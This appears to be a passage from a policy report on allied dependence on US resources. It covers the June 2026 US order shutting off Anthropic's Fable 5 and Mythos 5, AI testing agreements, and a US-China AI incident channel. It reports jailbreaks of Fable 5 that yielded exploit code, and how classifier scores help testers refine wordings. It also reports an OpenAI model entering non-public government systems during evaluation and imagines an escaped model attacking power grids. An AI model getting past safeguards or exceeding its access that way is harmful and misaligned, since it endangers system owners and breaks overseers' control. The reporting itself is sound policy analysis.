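The Fed decides who gets a swap line and can refuse to renew a temporary one. In March 2025, Reuters reported that some European officials had begun discussing whether they could still rely on the Fed for dollars under President Trump, although they thought the Fed was very unlikely to withhold them. The Fed is legally independent of the president and has strong reasons to lend, but neither fact gives a foreign central bank a right to the money.

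The US Treasury has its own smaller fund, which the administration controls directly. In October 2025, the Treasury used it to arrange a $20 billion swap line for Argentina, whose president, Javier Milei, is a political ally of Trump. Trump said before Argentina's legislative elections that the United States would not be generous if Milei lost. A borrower that expects such conditions cannot rely on the loan as the ECB relies on its standing line.

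The oil system has more contributors, but it too relies heavily on the United States. IEA rules do not require the United States to hold stocks, because it is a net exporter of oil, yet it accounted for about 40% of the pledges in March 2026. Its threat to ban diesel exports persuaded European governments to release more fuel, but also reminded them that their largest supplier might stop selling in an emergency.

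Other countries can try to reduce this dependence. Europe could pay to store more diesel, though replacing dollars is harder. China's central bank has swap lines with more than 30 other central banks, but they mainly provide renminbi. A bank that owes dollars still has to find someone willing to exchange renminbi for dollars.

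## The June 2026 US order on Anthropic's models and agreements on testing AI

Governments that want to test the most capable AI models depend on the United States, much as foreign banks depend on it for dollars, because American companies make most of those models. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested the models before release, but the British government reportedly had no chance of an exemption. The controls ended on June 30. In September, US officials asked American companies to keep other new models from British testers until the United States had checked those models. The officials reversed that position in October.

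### How testers get access to models

The network of AI security institutes has run several joint testing exercises. In the first, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could change the results. In a second, testers examined two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, and found that safeguards against harmful requests worked better in some languages than in others. In a third, in 2025, they tested AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and looked at fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, because institutes that use different methods cannot easily compare their results.

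The first two exercises used models whose developers had published the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone with enough computing power can run such a model, so testers do not need the developer's permission. But the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, and belonging to the network gives an institute no right to test those models.

Institutes therefore negotiate with the companies. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department. Both companies later renegotiated the agreements to match CAISI's new instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported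 that Google, Microsoft and xAI made similar agreements in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before their release. Britain has memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Such agreements can give testers much more access than ordinary customers get. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes letting US and UK government testers see the scores from its classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. With the scores, testers can tell whether a new wording came closer to getting through, instead of guessing what to change after each refusal. At critical times, the company and the testers were in touch every day.

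A company can stop giving this help at any time. Its home government can also forbid it to share a model, even if the company has an agreement with a foreign institute. The British testers cannot stop a release. In a House of Lords debate on June 16, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one member said that the British institute had found ways around the two models' safeguards before launch, including some that might reveal how to make dangerous substances. The member said Anthropic had released the models anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested them but did not address the claim.

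### From release to shutdown in three days

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order to create a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation would be voluntary, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strict safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to some members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted organisations that use it to find and repair software flaws.

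The next day, a well-known figure claimed on X to have defeated Fable 5's safeguards, according to Stanciuc's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had also found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. When they used it, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government issued the order after learning of Amazon's report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

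Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter. Export rules usually apply to published lists of goods and technologies, but such a letter lets the department require a single company to get a licence for a particular export. US law also counts sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris, and it included Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

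Anthropic could in principle have kept serving Americans, but people of every nationality used the same cloud service and the order took effect immediately, so the shutdown cut off American users too. The export bans of 2020, by contrast, were meant to keep masks for domestic use.

On June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The organisations that regained access were American. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the licence requirements "should circumstances change".

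The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it was still working with the government on expanding access to Mythos 5 to include foreign members of Project Glasswing.

### The disagreement over the danger

US officials feared that a jailbreak of Fable 5 would give anyone the hacking abilities of Mythos 5. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote on X that a trusted testing partner had found such a jailbreak, and that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, according to the aspicts newsletter's *US export control on Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Another official blamed the company's "recklessness" in its response, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).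 Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the administration also worried that intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia could get the models. If officials believed all this, they had good reason to hurry, because a hostile government would still know about any security flaws it had found with a model after the model was withdrawn.

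In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic replied that the danger was minor. It complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak would set a standard that could halt all new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

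Anthropic later tested whether other models could reproduce the results of the Amazon technique. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. This is fairly strong evidence against the claim that the jailbreak exposed unique abilities, though Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic also reports that CAISI examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

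Officials may have lifted the controls because Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw or because they had gained a closer working relationship with the company, so the outcome does not settle who was right in the dispute. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejects more harmless coding requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to future models, staff to work with federal testers, and computing power for the testers' research. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests.

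How the government reached its decision was also contentious. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The Miami Herald reported that specialists in export law doubted the department had the authority, because customers use AI models remotely and the rules do not control remote access. Members of Congress wrote to Lutnick on June 18 about what they called a "significant new application" of export control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

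### Britain's request for an exemption

The British government, then under Keir Starmer, spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore access for Britain. *Trump rejects UK plea for Anthropic AI ban exemption* (Stan, 2026) reports that a source close to Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of this. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, officials indicated that they were more likely to relax the controls for the whole world, which they eventually did for Fable 5. The account of the refusal comes from an unnamed source, but the two governments are not known to have agreed an exemption.

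Public statements do not make clear whether the British institute, or any other foreign government tester, kept access during the controls. The British minister told the Lords that the institute had tested both models before release and that they were now unavailable worldwide, but did not mention continuing access. The British government had said in March that it gives no running commentary on which models the institute can use (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

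The institute probably lost access. The order applied to any foreign person, Anthropic switched the models off for all users, and neither Lutnick nor the company publicly mentioned an exception for government testers. The ban even covered cyber defenders from partner countries, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). But Washington could have granted a licence privately. The institute was testing Mythos 5 by July, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident during that month's tests.

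A gap of less than three weeks would have done little to disrupt the testers' work, because they had finished their main tests before the release. It would have mattered more if they had needed to study a problem that emerged afterwards, such as Amazon's jailbreak. The company and the US government disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. An experienced foreign institute could have given an independent opinion, but only with access to Fable 5.

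Allied countries drew different lessons from the shutdown. In the House of Lords, the minister pointed to £1.6 billion of investment in British AI, including £1.1 billion for hardware. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, suggested that Britain train its own model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". A British model might give public services a fallback, but it would not help British testers find dangers in American models.

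Singapore's government was calmer. Its digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told parliament in a written answer on July 7 that frontier models were useful for research and cybersecurity but made up a small share of the country's demand for AI. The ministry planned to work with several providers and expected export controls and geopolitics to keep affecting access to the best models.

### British testers lose early access in September

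On September 1, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The company had not given the model to the British institute beforehand, although comparable American organisations had access, according to a *Financial Times* report described in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic gave no public reason. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist.

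At about the same time, the institute was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, the British government told IT Pro (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1 could therefore have been Anthropic's own choice. On September 22, however, both companies released more models, and the White House asked them not to share these with the institute until US officials had finished their own tests. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director.

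| Models | Release | Access for the British institute before release |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 9 | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late August or September | Yes |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | No, according to the *Financial Times* |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | US officials asked the companies to wait |

A senior US official told *Politico* that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, that might explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. But the institute had tested other models before their release, so either US officials had finished checking them early or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

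The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This motive makes access to AI more like access to vaccines than it first appears. Two countries can test the same model at once without depriving each other of it, but the first to get a powerful model can use it to repair its hospitals' and banks' software while everyone else waits. The benefit can be substantial. In October, British AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in government systems.

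The request to withhold models from British testers lasted less than three weeks. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed it, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). The next day, Narayan said Britain had worked closely with the United States to keep its early access and was "very confident" it could test the latest models. Asked whether this would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026).

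European Union testers waited longer. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September, after months of talks, and did not yet have Mythos 5.1.

The United States would also lose something if British testing stopped. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI. The British institute's published findings may also be harder for other governments to replace, because officials reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

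### How far this resembles an emergency

The June order is limited evidence about what would happen in a global emergency. It lasted 18 days and concerned one company. The models had not caused a pandemic, a war or a large AI-driven attack that allied governments were fighting at the time, and the shutdown cut off Americans along with everyone else. The network of institutes survived because its members had never promised each other access to companies' models.

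But the pressure on Washington was mild too. The US government cut off users in allied countries without warning over a suspected flaw in one product, and did not have to break an agreement to do it. In a major cyberattack, the United States would gain much more from reserving its best models for its own defenders. Britain could do little to punish it, because refusing to cooperate on testing would mainly hurt Britain, which would lose its remaining access.

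The US might also be more generous with AI access in a real attack. American companies and armed forces rely on software and networks in allied countries, so an attacker who breaks into a British bank may soon reach American ones. The Federal Reserve lent dollars abroad in 2008 and 2020 for a similar reason. Whether officials would see AI access this way probably depends on how much they trust foreign users to keep the model secure, which was already their main worry in June.

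The September request may be the better guide to how an emergency would affect testing. It was aimed directly at a foreign institute and gave American defenders priority. Because the arrangement depended on the companies' consent, US officials could interrupt it with a request rather than an export order.

### Whether the United States now licenses AI models

Since June, American analysts have argued over whether the voluntary testing system has become a licensing system in practice. Officially it has not, since the June 2 executive order disclaims any mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the administration would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new law from Congress to create such a system lawfully. In July, a White House official also told CNBC that the administration does not approve private companies' releases, as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration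 is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported.

On June 26, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of organisations that the government had approved. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the limits but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". Also on June 26, Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cited the treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI as proof that the voluntary programme in practice required approval in advance. Two people told CNBC that by July the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

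The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, calls the system licensing in disguise. It argues that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, and that the informal process is worse than a formal one because companies cannot trace or dispute its decisions. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches a similar conclusion. An October article in *Lawfare*, a publication on national security law, also describes a "de facto" licensing system, with many open questions.

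The critics are right that the government has had control over some releases. It is harder to tell whether the government now controls all of them, because the administration reportedly finished its framework for frontier models in early August but did not publish it. *The Information* reported that, in early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

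The secrecy of the rules may matter more to foreign testers than whether the system counts as licensing. Because the rules are unpublished, an allied institute can't look up whether it needs permission, whom to ask or how long an answer should take, and it may learn of a restriction only when a company stops sharing a model.

### How allies could secure access

Some British critics want to make testing compulsory. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth". One member of the Lords proposed giving the institute the power to delay dangerous models. Such a law could deal with a company that refuses to cooperate, because the company would risk losing British customers. It would not work against a US order, because a company that could not legally share its model with British testers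 would have to keep it off the British market.

Cooperation between allied institutes has a similar limit. Sharing staff and methods can improve each institute's testing, but none of them can supply the leading American models. UK AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May and a joint statement with Germany on June 30, the day the United States lifted its controls.

Researchers at the University of Surrey propose that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Lutnick's June 26 letter offers a practical model, because it exempted named organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement. The United States could put allied institutes on a standing list of exempt organisations before the next order, with agreed rules on who may use a model and how to protect it. That would resemble the Federal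 Reserve's permanent swap lines, whose terms and accounts were already in place when the pandemic began.

A guarantee would require the United States to accept some limit on its freedom to act, which it has shown little wish to do. Even the June 26 exemptions could be revoked. A guarantee that Washington could suspend might still be worth having if it had to give notice and reasons first, since the British government spent the first weekend of the June shutdown trying to find out whether an exemption was possible.

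## The US-China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. By early December, neither had said publicly which incidents count, who would answer or what would follow an alert. Rival governments have had emergency lines since 1963, and these have helped when both leaders wanted to talk. But Chinese officials refused or ignored American calls in several crises. For its part, the United States gave even its closest allies no warning of the June order on Anthropic's models, and it trusts China far less.

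### What the two governments agreed

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, days before President Xi Jinping's state visit. The proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue within the two countries' regular trade talks. American and Chinese officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular dialogue followed.

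After the summit, each government published its own summary. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two passages on AI, which are nearly identical apart from the name of the technology. The White House calls it "super intelligence", or SI, President Trump's preferred term. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use this term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout.

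| Subject | US account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Topics for November | Testing before release, human control, alerts | Risks and benefits, with no further detail |
| Guardrails (Shenzhen, November 19) | "Minimum guardrails", undefined | Not mentioned |
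| Military AI (Shenzhen) | Humans must take part in major military decisions | AI must stay under human control; no mention of the military |

The difference in names is harmless if both governments mean all advanced AI. But "superintelligence" usually refers to systems far more capable than people, so a government that wanted to stay silent could argue that an accident with a less capable model was not an SI incident.

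In an interview published on October 3, Bessent was still planning to propose the notification process, and said he thought Beijing would agree (Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The presidents had apparently agreed in principle to a channel before anyone had written the procedure. Bessent also said his talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng had covered uncontrolled AI agents, as well as terrorists and other non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks.

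On November 10, Bessent described the channel as a direct way to alert the other side to serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). One purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

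The Shenzhen summit on November 19 added little detail. BigGo Finance reported that Trump told NBC he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". The same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulation meant to control or suppress SI.

China's English-language account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), quotes neither phrase and does not mention the channel. In it, Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and says AI must always remain under human control. According to Xinhua's longer Chinese-language report, Trump named super intelligence, along with farm products and energy, as an area for more cooperation.

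The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne. This is compatible with Xi's words but is more specific and goes well beyond them. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, more than a week later, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Presidents Biden and Xi had made a narrower commitment in November 2024, affirming that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

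It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the governments had not announced a separate date for the dialogue, according to EconoTimes, and neither is known to have announced a session since. They may count the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, or officials may have met privately. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

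### What they have left open

An event in June 2026 shows how hard it would be to define a reportable incident. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the system had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Washington might have considered this a minor security breach, while Beijing might have seen an American intrusion into a government network.

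The governments also have not said who would answer an alert. Economic officials have handled the talks so far, and they may not be the right people to deal with an emergency such as a failing power grid. The two militaries have separately agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Without a clear division of labour, each office could assume that another was handling the alert. The link to trade talks is also a weakness because the current tariff truce expires in January 2027.

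Bessent has said only that notification should be swift. A useful rule would set a deadline in hours, counted from when a government first suspects an incident. The 24-hour limit in the health regulations starts only after a government has assessed the event.

The least developed part of the channel is what happens after an alert. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common understanding of how to respond, so one could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could slow even this. EconoTimes reported both views.

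The arrangement does not include third countries, even though an American or Chinese model could easily cause damage in one. China says it is willing to continue the dialogue but wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the US government took about twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments opened a direct line in August 1963. It used a pair of teleprinter links rather than a telephone because written messages are less likely to be mistranslated and give leaders time to think. Each side wrote in its own language, and operators sent test messages every hour.

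The line was first used in a major crisis on June 5, 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Premier Alexei Kosygin's message arrived at the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara later recalled that the link ended there, so he had to have it extended to the White House. Hourly tests had shown that the machines worked but had not revealed this problem, because test messages did not need to reach the president.

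Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged about 20 messages in six days, which made both governments' intentions clearer but did not settle their dispute. On June 8, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*, in what Israel said was a mistake. Soviet commanders could see American aircraft heading towards the area but could not tell their purpose, so Johnson used the line to explain that they were only going to investigate. Two days later, Kosygin used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria, and Johnson moved ships closer to the Syrian coast.

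A less famous agreement from 1971 is closer to what an AI channel would need. It requires the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon is involved must also try to make it harmless. The US-China texts on AI don't describe the events they cover or specify what the country of origin must do.

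Earlier channels between governments have also covered computer attacks. In 2013, the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear notification centres for warnings about cyber incidents. On October 31, 2016, the Obama administration used that link to warn Moscow against interfering in the American election. The message arrived, but Russia continued to deny responsibility. The United States and China agreed on a hotline for cybercrime in 2015, as part of a ministerial dialogue that lapsed within a few years.

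### The convention after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded early on April 26, 1986. Two days later, workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radioactive material from elsewhere. Moscow did not publicly admit the accident until that evening.

Governments then wrote the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in a few months, and it came into force in October 1986. A member state must report an accident at its civilian or military nuclear facilities if the accident may release radioactive material across a border and affect safety in another state. It must inform the affected states "forthwith", directly or through the IAEA, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. Each state must name a contact point that is available at all hours. The duty does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would report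 those voluntarily.

The convention therefore settles most of the questions the AI texts leave open, but it still relies on the state where the accident happened to judge how serious it was. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106. No state reported an accident, even after the IAEA asked. Masson and colleagues later traced the material to the southern Urals in Russia, where there is a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russian authorities denied the plant was responsible. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to be dangerous, so Russia may not have had a legal duty to notify anyone.

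Any country downwind of a radiation release can measure it and estimate where it came from. Software crosses borders without leaving a comparable trail, and an attacker can rent servers in another country or copy another group's methods. A government that caused an AI accident would therefore have a better chance of hiding it, and an innocent government would find it harder to prove it wasn't responsible.

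### Calls that China did not take

On April 1, 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American plane landed on the island with 24 crew members. American diplomats and officers called their Chinese contacts for hours without reaching anyone who would discuss the collision. The US ambassador got his first meeting about twelve hours after it happened, although a hotline had linked the two presidents since 1998. China released the crew after eleven days.

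By 2023, the two defence ministries had their own telephone link. On February 4 of that year, immediately after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and later said the American action had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. It had already suspended several military contacts in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then House speaker, visited Taiwan. The two countries restored these contacts only after a presidential summit in November 2023.

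The causes were political rather than technical. Chinese officers generally cannot discuss a crisis with foreigners until the Communist Party's leaders have decided on a position, so a quick answer could damage an officer's career. Beijing also treats military contact as part of the wider relationship and reduces it when it objects to Washington's conduct. Some Chinese strategists see a further reason to leave calls unanswered, because they think a reliable crisis line would make American forces more willing to take risks near China, much as a seat belt might encourage a reckless driver.

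China has taken some difficult calls from the United States. In October 2020 and January 2021, General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. Milley was giving China useful information, whereas in 2001 and 2023 Washington wanted an explanation or access to a crew. An alert that an American model may have escaped would also give China information it needs, so officials might answer it more readily than a complaint.

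Either government might not believe a warning from the other, though. In September, before the Washington summit, Trump dismissed fears of AI as a "sick conspiracy" to help China, while Chinese state-backed media suspected that American warnings were meant to help the United States.

### A blackout of unclear origin

Suppose grid operators in Spain, Thailand and Brazil lose control of their substations within minutes of each other. In the first hour, each country treats the failure as a domestic problem. By the second hour, engineers have found the same program on all three networks. By the third, they suspect an AI agent, because the program changes its methods whenever they block it. The program runs on rented servers in several countries, and politicians are already accusing Russia and China.

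At hour 4, an American company tells the US government that one of its unreleased models may have escaped. The company estimates a one-in-five chance that this model is responsible and needs another 24 hours to be sure. Chinese officials are also unsure of the source, since criminals could have built the agent from a Chinese model with published weights.

If Washington warned China at once, it could get help finding and shutting down servers there and learn whether Chinese engineers had seen the same program. The warning would also reduce the danger that somebody retaliates against the wrong country. If the model turned out to be American, an early admission would look much better than a late one.

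But an alert could reveal that the company has a model that can attack power grids, and roughly how it works. Other governments might demand compensation. Beijing might publish the message and call the blackout an American attack. The company, facing lawsuits, would press officials to wait for proof. Countries that reported outbreaks promptly have faced travel bans, and an AI-producing country could expect similar bans on its models.

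A rough calculation, with every harm measured in hours of blackout damage, shows how these risks can delay a warning. It assumes that a warning stops the damage if the American model is responsible and achieves nothing otherwise, and that the government will confess once it is certain. It also assumes that admitting possible responsibility is as harmful as 10 hours of blackout damage.

- At hour 4, warning costs 10. Waiting for certainty costs 0.2 × (24 + 10) = 6.8 on average, because the model will probably prove innocent. The government waits.
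- At hour 16, new evidence raises the chance to one in two, with 12 hours of investigation left. Waiting now costs 0.5 × (12 + 10) = 11, so the government sends the warning.

The alert is 12 hours later than it could have been, even though the channel works and nobody lies. If an admission meant a loss of only 3, the government would send the alert at hour 4, since waiting would mean an expected loss of 0.2 × (24 + 3) = 5.4. The two countries could reduce the loss from sending an alert by agreeing in advance that alerts are confidential and do not admit responsibility. A standard message might state only that a model is missing and list the technical signs others can use to recognise it.

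Making alerts easier to send would also produce more false alarms. If alerts went out whenever an incident had a one-in-five chance of being real, four out of five would be wrong, and a tired duty officer in Beijing might stop passing them on. Even if Washington and Beijing exchanged alerts perfectly, Spain, Thailand and Brazil would still be waiting for someone to tell them.

### Crisis exercises

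RAND, an American research organisation, has used role-play to study this kind of emergency. In its "Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence) exercises, participants act as senior members of the US National Security Council. In one scenario, "Robot Insurgency", AI-driven cyberattacks hit American infrastructure, at first without a clear culprit. Participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. They considered deterrence and retaliation when they suspected a foreign government, but when they suspected an AI acting on its own, they concentrated on containing it and found cooperation with rivals more attractive. This suggests that an early message about a model's origin could change a government's response, if that government believes the message.

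Another game, *Intelligence Rising*, covers a longer period. Teams play governments and AI companies, choose policies and research projects, and face the results over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. It found that races between teams tended to be destabilising and that avoiding a catastrophe usually required international cooperation.

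Such games are better for finding missing plans than for predicting behaviour. Participants do not face voters or risk losing their jobs, and the facilitators decide how the simulated technology behaves. Americans playing Chinese leaders may also be more willing to talk than the real leaders would be.

The two governments are not known to have held a joint exercise for the AI channel. Kelly and colleagues argue that the governments need a habit of talking before the first AI crisis. Regular drills would help build that habit. Testing whether an alert reaches someone with authority to act could have exposed the Pentagon's missing connection before 1967. A similar test might show Beijing and Washington which office is supposed to answer.

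### Warnings during the autumn cyberattacks

The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 gave governments a reason to share information. On November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. On December 5, the FBI warned that such campaigns had targeted critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

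These warnings were public, so officials in Beijing could read them. Little public evidence shows what governments told each other privately, and neither the United States nor China is known to have sent an alert through the new channel, which may not have been working by then. The US government did complain publicly, as when Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" on television.

China has its own reasons to want warnings. Bessent said in October that Chinese officials had not realised how powerful their country's open models were. He pointed to an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic, as Brown reported. In such a case, an American company may learn of a Chinese accident before the Chinese government does, so the useful warning would come from the United States, which did not build the model. Bessent's public description of the channel, under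 which a government reports incidents involving its own models, does not clearly cover such a warning.

The autumn attacks may also have been too gradual for an incident channel. They were many separate intrusions over several months, mostly using familiar methods, and perhaps no single intrusion was serious enough for either government to contact the other.

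## Agreements on chips and computing power

A limit on computing power could stop anyone from building a dangerous model. Training the most capable models takes many thousands of specialised chips, which come from a few companies and are hard to hide in large numbers. Rival governments have not agreed on any such limit, and existing controls are mostly national. The United States and China each restrict exports that the other's AI industry needs, and can tighten these rules quickly. Researchers have drafted agreements that would cap training, register data centres or build limits into the chips. But a state that took over its own registered data centres in a crisis might finish a major banned training run in under two weeks.

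### Existing controls

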